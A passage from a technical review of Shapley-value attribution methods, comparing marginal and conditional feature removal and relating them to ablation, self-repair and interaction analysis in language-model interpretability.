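If the features are correlated, the two games usually give different scores. Take the linear model $f(x) = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The marginal score of $x_1$ is $\beta_1x_1$. Rozenfeld gives the conditional scores as

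$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2x_2 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

This assumes that the expected value of one feature is a linear function of the other, as it is for jointly normal data. The correlation moves credit from one feature to the other but leaves the total unchanged.

### Two identical features

The extreme case is two features that are always equal. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, so the model's output doesn't depend on $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 half the time and both $-1$ the other half, so each has a mean of 0. The input to explain is $(1,1)$.

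| Features present | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0 | 1/2 |

The games differ only when $x_2$ is present alone. Under marginal removal, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, so the average output is 0. Under conditional removal, $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the average output is 1.

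The pair's total score is 1 in both games, because efficiency requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is the same in both. An analyst who grouped $x_1$ and $x_2$ and reported only the group's score would therefore not need to choose between the games. This holds because the pair contains all the players. If other features were correlated with the pair, its total could depend on the choice too.

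Three other models give the same output as $f$ on every input in the data, so it is not obvious that $x_2$ should get zero attribution.

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 11 and −10 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

These models produce the same outputs on real data, and most of the dispute is about whether their explanations should differ.

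### Removal as an intervention

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined its scores by the conditional game. That game is hard to compute, so they approximated it with marginal draws, which would be exact if the features were independent. Other researchers then looked for better approximations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal game was the right one to compute in the first place.

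Their argument separates the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. In the world, one feature may cause another, or something else may cause both. For the model, all that matters is that the inputs cause the output. An analyst can change one input and leave the others alone, however the features are related in the world. Causal inference has a notation for this, in which $do(X_S = x_S)$ means forcing the features in $S$ to take the values $x_S$. The expected output is then

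$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal game before subtracting the constant. Conditioning on $X_S = x_S$ means observing these values instead of imposing them, and an observation also changes what we should expect of the other inputs. This is how $x_2$ gets half the credit for an output that it cannot affect.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two games on linear models, taking the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. They used simulated data with three and ten features, and smartphone sensor recordings from which they repeatedly picked four measurements at random and predicted one from the other three. The marginal scores were closer to the true contributions. However, this definition of the true contribution is also the formula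 for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so any difference between the two games counts as an error in the conditional scores. The experiment can therefore show how much the scores differ, but it can't establish which are right.

Rozenfeld extends the causal argument to criticize conditional removal. Suppose there are two features and $X_1$ causes $X_2$. Earlier work on causal Shapley values gives $X_1$ the credit $v(\{1\})$, which includes its effect through $X_2$, and gives $X_2$ the remainder, $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})$. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, the roles are reversed. The conditional Shapley values are the average of these two results. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal assumes causal links in both directions between correlated features, and is therefore unsound.

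This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects. But the average is the definition of the Shapley value for two players, with one term for each order in which the players can join. An analyst can use conditional scores to measure how informative each feature is about the output without assuming that either feature causes the other.

### Impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Removing the third input means combining $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the product from a different row. The training data included nothing like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still affects the scores.

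*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters on a task with a known answer. (The data manifold is the region where real data lie.) The data were 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds of point perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the five features that break the pattern. Marginal scores failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional scores failed far less often.

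Marginal removal failed because it creates its own outliers. If it combines normal features from a point whose hidden value is 1 with normal features from a point whose hidden value is 0, the combined point also breaks the pattern. The detector flags it, so normal features get credit for being unusual.

Frye and colleagues also showed that a model's developer can exploit marginal removal. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero in the second network, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate deception, in which Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real inputs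 but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates.

A defender of marginal removal can reply that a score of zero for sex is correct if the network no longer responds to that input. An auditor can check separately whether its predictions still disadvantage women by comparing the predictions for men and women. This reply works for the census model but not for Slack's models or the outlier detector, where the scores are misleading because of how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive in use.

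Rozenfeld considers these problems practical, not fundamental, because they come from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly. More data would help with rare combinations, but not with two features that are always equal, since there could be no real examples of what the model should do when they differ. The scores of 11 and $-10$ in the table would stay the same with more data.

### What conditional removal costs

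Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but the analyst needs to know which values of the missing features are likely given the remaining ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation with $d$ features needs $2^d$ different distributions, which is more than a million for 20 features.

Taking these distributions directly from the data rarely works. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input none of whose values appears elsewhere in the data, as often happens with continuous measurements. Every nonempty coalition then matches only that input. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. They showed this problem on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount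 of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating similar values as matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had to be.

In practice, conditional removal requires a second model that describes the data. Frye and colleagues trained one kind of network to fill in missing features and another to predict a coalition's worth directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data instead. Any error in the second model can affect the scores. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, bounds the resulting error in scores that measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset. If the analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence between features, that error is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler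 divergence, a standard measure of how much the assumed distribution differs from the true one.

Conditional removal can credit features that the model does not use, even if the distribution of the data is known perfectly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then included body mass index (BMI) among the players, although the model did not use it. Conditional removal gave BMI credit because it is correlated with the other features, and their scores became relatively smaller. Marginal removal gave BMI no credit.

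Sundararajan and Najmi explain that this does not break the null player axiom, because the axiom is about the game, and a feature that the model ignores can still change a coalition's worth. In the example with identical features, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises its worth from 0 to 1 under conditional removal, so $x_2$ is not a null player. Shapley's uniqueness proof applies to each game separately, so it can't settle the dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi favour the fixed baseline and prove that its scores are the only ones to satisfy a set of axioms about the model itself, one of which requires a feature that the model ignores to get 0.

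Another consequence is that the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues take a model with features $A$ and $B$ and add a feature $C$ that always equals $B$. Under conditional removal, the score of $A$ changes from

$$\tfrac12\,v(A) + \tfrac12\,[v(AB) - v(B)] \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac13\,v(A) + \tfrac23\,[v(AB) - v(B)].$$

Two people auditing effectively the same model could therefore report different scores for $A$ if only one of them included a redundant column. The same thing happened when an SAE split the Texas feature into two copies. As in that case, Owen values restore the original score for $A$ if $B$ and $C$ form a group.

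### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither game is better in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and say an analyst should choose based on whether the model or the data needs explaining.

Their example for marginal removal is a loan applicant who wants to know how to improve the decision. They trained a logistic regression on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a logistic regression, because a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing its average with the applicant's value.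 But the same property makes marginal scores suitable for the applicant's question.

Chen and colleagues support conditional removal with the example of a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to choose one gene from a correlated set and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score, because conditional removal also credits genes that the regression ignored. A biologist could instead change the regression. When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores spread the credit as well.

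An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the link between conditional scores and the data. They trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had used ecstasy. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the original model's conditional scores, averaged over the data.

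However, a feature can be informative about an outcome without affecting it in the way its score suggests. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In the paper's simulation, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Suppose the reading is 130. If the intake was 20, we would expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is likely. If the intake was 110, we would expect 129 without diabetes and 169 with it, so diabetes is unlikely. A high carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative score, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

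Marginal removal would not avoid this, because an accurate predictor lowers its estimate for patients who ate more. Martin and Haufe propose scoring each feature while treating the others as interventions instead of observations. In their example, this gives carbohydrates no credit, as it should, but the method requires knowing what causes what in the data.

Kumar and colleagues see serious faults in both games and consider Shapley values unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues answer that having two games is not a flaw if each suits a different purpose. But Kumar and colleagues also raise a problem that remains when the features are independent, so the choice of game makes no difference. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each have a mean of 0, every coalition except the full one is worth 0. Each feature then gets $1/d$ of the output, even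 if one has a much larger value than the rest.

### Where the dispute stands

Gnasso wrote in September 2026 that the choice between marginal and conditional removal is "not a settled matter", and that the two measure different things. Gnasso uses conditional removal to find which features carry information about a prediction, but accepts marginal removal as a principled way to study the effect of changing those features. Recent versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for models built from decision trees, use marginal removal by default.

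Researchers still follow different conventions. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) adopts marginal removal, although its method also works with conditional removal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as standard and leaves out marginal removal. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also chooses conditional removal, arguing that the alternatives emphasize the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics.

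The term "interventional" is also used inconsistently. Chen and colleagues, like many others, use it for marginal removal because of the causal argument for that method. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for draws that follow the causal structure of the data, so that setting one feature also changes the features it causes. The two methods define different games unless the features have no effect on one another.

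Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state which game they use and which reference data or baseline. Giving the game's formula is safer than giving only its name. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe the method of Frye and colleagues as an interventional calculation restricted to realistic inputs, but its formula is that of the conditional game. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal scores by default, and also discussing conditional scores when features are correlated for a structural reason, such as one column being a function of another.

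## Why does the independence assumption fail inside a network?

Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores when features are independent. Some model inputs are nearly independent, but features inside a network rarely are, because the network computes all of them from the same input and many of them from each other. This dependence has four main sources.

- Shared input: a prompt about Dallas activates a Dallas feature and a Texas feature together, even if neither feeds into the other.
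- Order of computation: each layer is a function of the layers before it, so fixing all of layer 9 leaves nothing in layer 10 free to vary.
- Redundancy: several parts may carry the same information, like the two copies of the Texas feature.
- Compensation: when someone ablates one part, later parts may change their output in a way that makes up for the loss.

These dependencies make conditional removal hard to use on activations. A few hundred continuous activations are probably enough to identify the prompt, and the prompt determines every other activation, so there are no alternative values to draw for the missing ones. Sundararajan and Najmi had a similar problem with diabetes records, which more patients would have eased, but more prompts won't help much if the kept activations already determine the missing ones.

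### Parts that react to each other

Keeping an input feature means keeping its value, but keeping an internal part is ambiguous once an earlier part has been ablated. The later part can either recompute its activation from the changed inputs or stay frozen at its original activation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the difference. An early part adds some amount to a token's logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability. A later part reads that amount and subtracts 70% of it. If the early part adds 1 and ablation sets a part's output to zero, the two meanings give different games.

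| Parts present | Later part reacts | Later part frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Early only | 1 | 1 |
| Later only | 0 | −0.7 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of early part** | 0.65 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of later part** | −0.35 | −0.7 |

Most ablation studies run the rest of the network as usual, so later parts change in response to the ablation. Choosing all the players from one layer avoids the ambiguity over whether later players should change, because parts of the same layer are computed in parallel. But this leaves out interactions between layers, which is why Ghorbani and Zou rejected it.

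### Self-repair

Researchers call compensation after an ablation self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda start from a head's direct effect (DE), the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If no later part reacts, ablating the head should change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the discrepancy:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

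Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in several families of language models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but the repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later parts of the network might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and overcompensate on another, so that the correct token scored higher than before the ablation.

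Some of this is a side effect of normalisation. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

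With a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough.

They trace another part of self-repair to neurons that normally subtract from what the head writes, as in the two-part example. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

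The best-studied case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The margin between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

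*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to two heads other than the backups. These heads normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the name movers are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does not involve anything switching on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps towards the values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's two values and $\Delta$ is its value on the matched statement minus its original value, replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

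$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. If a part switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay constant until some threshold, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these supported the verdict more as the original signal weakened. On this account, the units were already responding to the signal in the intact model, and ablation only reveals that response. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked.

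The evidence for four of the models comes from one task and one token position. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task followed the same rule. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation and contributed more as they removed more name movers.

Under either account, ablating one part at a time understates its importance. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The Shapley value can distinguish them because it includes coalitions in which the main component is missing. If one head and a perfect backup can each produce the answer, both get 1/2. The backup gets half the credit even on a prompt where it did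 nothing, so the score reflects both what the network did and what it could do after damage.

Self-repair also affects the choice between Shapley and Owen values, because the two differ only when three or more players interact. A backup head that matters only after three name movers are removed is part of a four-head interaction.

### Ablations and their input-level counterparts

The common ablations resemble the choices for removed inputs.

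| Ablation | Stand-in value | Closest choice for inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Fixed baseline of zeros |
| Mean | Average activation over reference prompts | Fixed baseline at the average |
| Resample | Activation from a random other prompt | Marginal removal |
| Contrasting prompt | Activation from a prompt with the key words changed | Baseline matched to the case |

Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is off on most prompts, but not for the output of most attention heads. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. LayerNorm's divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they used a resampled output, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zero.

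A value of zero also doesn't necessarily mean "no information". Suppose a neuron takes the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Under the formula of Ahmad and colleagues, setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes it past its value for "false". On the false statement, it is a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

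Marginal removal averages the model's outputs over values of the removed features drawn from the data, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. Mean ablation instead sets the removed features to their average values and runs the model once, $f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}])$. The results agree if the rest of the network is linear, which it usually isn't.

Resample ablation is marginal removal applied to activations. Taking all the replacement values from one prompt is like drawing a whole row of data, and using a different prompt for each part is like drawing each value separately. But if the ablated parts are in different layers, the later part gets a value from a run in which the earlier parts were intact.

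Patching from a contrasting prompt can give credit only to what differs between the prompts, just as the lender who sets the baseline age to the applicant's own age can give age no credit. It resembles conditional removal because the replacement activations are consistent with most of the original prompt. However, those activations depend on the contrasting prompt's wording, not on which activations are in the coalition, so the two methods define different games. Researchers also have to construct a suitable pair of prompts, which is easy for swapped names but not for most of what a language model does.

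Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the stand-in by optimization. They point out that an ablation deletes information the network needed and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they use the constant $a^*$ that brings the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones on average over a task. No stand-in chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage, because a random stand-in's expected loss is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

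For the median component in GPT-2 Small on the name task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the usual ablations is therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with a contrasting prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

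Optimal ablation is harder to apply to Shapley or Owen values because they require removing many different sets of players. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. It learns one constant vector per component, starting from the component's mean, and reuses that vector throughout the search. Constants that are best individually need not be best when many components are missing. Finding new constants for every coalition would preserve the guarantee but require a separate optimization for each.

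### Activations that never occur

A network's computation is fully known, so overwriting an activation has an exact causal meaning. Janzing and colleagues had to argue that a model's inputs are separate from the things they describe in the world. Activations don't need this argument because they themselves cause the output. But overwriting them may create a combination of activations that no prompt can produce.

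Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are always both 0 or both 3, equally often, and both are 3 on the current prompt.

| Replacement | Possible results for (a, b) |
|---|---|
| b alone, from another prompt | (3, 0) or (3, 3) |
| Both, from the same other prompt | (0, 0) or (3, 3) |
| Both, from different prompts | (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) or (3, 3) |
| Both, by their means | (1.5, 1.5) |

Only the joint draw from a single prompt always gives a natural combination of values. The others can give unnatural combinations, which matter if a later neuron reacts to them. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, a-b)$ and always outputs 0 in normal use. If we resample $b$ while keeping $a = 3$, its average output is 1.5. All the other coalitions give 0, so the Shapley values are 0.75 for $a$ and −0.75 for $b$, even though the neuron is never active in normal use.

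Putting $a$ and $b$ in one group correctly gives the group a score of 0. Their individual Owen values are still 0.75 and −0.75, because the Owen formula includes coalitions in which only one member of the group is present. Mean ablation can go wrong even when it replaces both features. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, 1 - |a - 1.5|)$ is 0 on every real prompt but 1 when $a$ is set to its mean.

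Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Enough patches can produce activations outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because in such a box any allowed value of one feature can occur with any allowed value of another.

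Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on real models, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples are from each other. These shifts can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ has no effect. They are a problem when they activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, particularly if the output is the one the researcher expected, because the patch then appears to confirm a mechanism that doesn't operate in the intact network.

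*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains why these cases are difficult to detect. In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a detector can't be checked against known answers. Distance from natural activations isn't enough to identify these cases, because the point $(3, 0)$ is equally far from $(3, 3)$ whether or not any later neuron responds to the difference.

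In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) defend using unnatural values. They define their scores as effects of an intervention, so the model's behavior on unusual combinations is part of what they intend to measure. This definition is consistent and suits someone who plans to edit the network and wants to know what deleting $b$ would do. It is less convincing as an account of how the network produced an answer. An applicant might really change one input to a credit model, but no prompt can produce $(3, 0)$. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, which keeps an ablated network closer to its normal state but doesn't guarantee natural activations.

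### All 1,024 coalitions of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues also ran every coalition of ten GPT-2 Small heads on the name task. The ten were three name movers, four "S-inhibition" heads (which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name), and three heads that detect earlier or repeated tokens. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over 30 sentences with altered names, and measured the margin between the right and wrong names on 30 prompts. They repeated this with five sets of prompts.

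These 1,024 values would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values, or exact Owen values for any grouping of the ten heads. Aghilar and colleagues used them for a different decomposition, based on each head's marginal contributions to all 512 coalitions of the other nine. They call the smallest contribution the head's uniqueness $U$. Redundancy $R$ is the contribution to the empty coalition minus the smallest contribution, and synergy $S$ is the largest contribution minus the contribution to the empty coalition. The three add up to the largest contribution.

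| Head (layer.number) | Role | Joining empty coalition | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction (continues repeated patterns) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

A head can help or harm depending on which others are present, so any single score for it averages over very different effects. Head 10.0 looks harmful when the other nine are missing but can add 0.78 to the margin when certain heads are present.

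For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues compared the effect of adding both with the sum of the effects of adding each alone. Synergy is the largest amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum in any coalition, and redundancy is the largest shortfall. Pairs of one induction and one S-inhibition head had the most synergy, 0.383 on average, and almost no redundancy (0.003). The duplicate-token and induction heads were the clearest substitutes, with redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs of name movers averaged more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), as did pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.200 and 0.039), although Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mostly redundant.

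The results also depend on which heads count as players. The ten did not include the known backups or the heads that suppress names, so these kept running in every coalition and could compensate for heads that were removed. When the set was extended to 26 heads, including both kinds, head 8.6's contribution to the empty coalition fell from 0.47 to 0.02, and its largest contribution rose from 1.82 to 2.59. Pairs of name movers became slightly more redundant than synergistic, at 0.236 against 0.203. Some of the change may be sampling error, since 26 heads have 67 million coalitions, too many to run them all.

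Aghilar and colleagues report how sensitive their scores are to the reference data for small networks with tabular inputs. Switching between two reference distributions changed redundancy and synergy by about 0.1 on average, and by nearly 0.2 on the dataset with the richest interactions. They don't report this sensitivity for the GPT-2 heads, so we don't know how much those results would change with zero or resample ablation.

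The paper's main theorem is about scores for pairs of features. Take three independent binary inputs and a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If any input is missing, the average output is 1/2 whatever the others are, so the only nonzero interaction involves all three. Some standard pair scores are 0 and don't reflect this interaction, while others are 1/4 or −1/4, which makes it look like pairwise effects. The $U$, $R$ and $S$ scores are 0, 0 and 1/2 for each input, which correctly shows that the inputs matter only together.

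The theorem covers this model, and Aghilar and colleagues say that other kinds of interaction need separate analysis. The Shapley value has a related limitation. When the output is 1, it gives each input 1/6, as it would if the three inputs each contributed 1/6 separately. Grouping the first two inputs changes the scores to 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, which don't reveal the three-way interaction either.

### Shapley values within a single head

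Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use a game small enough to solve exactly. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from other tokens to decide how much weight each gets, then collects their values using those weights. The players are the head's query, key and value activations. Players in the coalition take their activations from the original prompt and the rest take theirs from a contrasting prompt. The game's value $v$ measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the three players, the Shapley value of the query is

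$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13[v(Q) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac16[v(QK) - v(K)] + \tfrac16[v(QV) - v(V)] + \tfrac13[v(QKV) - v(KV)].$$

Eight coalitions are enough to compute all three scores. The query got most of the credit in name movers, and the key got most of it in S-inhibition heads. The game ends at the head's own output, so later parts of the model can't compensate. The scores therefore avoid self-repair, but they don't measure an effect on the model's answer. Some coalitions also combine a query from one prompt with keys from another, which can produce attention weights that neither prompt would produce.

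The query and key jointly set the attention weights, so they form a natural group. Saurez and colleagues did not compute Owen values, but doing so with the groups $\{Q,K\}$ and $\{V\}$ would only require changing all four weights in the formula to 1/4, using the same eight runs.

### Training parts that can be removed in any combination

The methods so far take a network's parts as given and look for a good way to remove them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) instead describes how to train a decomposition whose parts are meant to be removable. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the number of important subcomponents and requires the output to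 stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant ones is partly or fully removed. There are too many combinations to check, so training uses some chosen at random and others that an optimizer picks to change the output the most.

This rule is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant parts can be removed together. In the example with $\max(0, a-b)$, setting both features to 0 leaves the output at 0, so a test that removes everything at once would call both unimportant. But removing only $b$ raises the output to 3, so $b$ must count as important under the stricter rule. With $b$ kept at 3, removing $a$ doesn't change the output.

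Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 were important at each token. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when they scaled down unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, and to 2.94 when they removed all those with an importance of zero. Giving the method more subcomponents didn't increase the number it used, so it appears to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs.

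However, removing some combinations of parts damages the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues searched for such combinations and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original predictions and those after removal. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

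Shapley or Owen values would still be needed even with a perfect decomposition of this kind, because the training condition applies only while the important parts remain in place. If one part produces the answer and another is a perfect backup, marking only one of them as important satisfies the condition, since the other can then be removed without changing the answer. But the unmarked part still determines the answer whenever the marked one is missing, so it is not a null player, and the Shapley value gives each part 1/2.

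## When does grouping make attributions stable in theory?

Under marginal removal, two models that agree on all real data can still get very different attribution scores. Grouping features that depend on each other can fix this for group scores, but the scores of individual features within a group can stay as unstable as before.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), who worked at the credit card company Discover, work out when grouping makes attributions to model inputs stable in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*. Their main example comes from United States law, which requires lenders to tell applicants which factors counted against them. If a lender retrains its model and the new version makes almost the same predictions, an applicant who tries again should get almost the same reasons.

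### Comparing two models

Let $f$ and $g$ be two models with the same input features, and let $X$ be a random row of real data. The distance between the models is the root mean square difference between their outputs:

$$\|f-g\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]}.$$

The distance between two explanations is defined in the same way, with the squared differences summed over the features. An attribution method is stable in this sense if there is a constant $C$ such that the explanations of any two models $f$ and $g$ are at most $C\|f-g\|$ apart.

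This definition concerns changes to the model, not differences between inputs, so a stable method could still give very different scores for a prompt and its paraphrase. It also averages over inputs, so a stable method's scores for a few rare inputs could change a lot.

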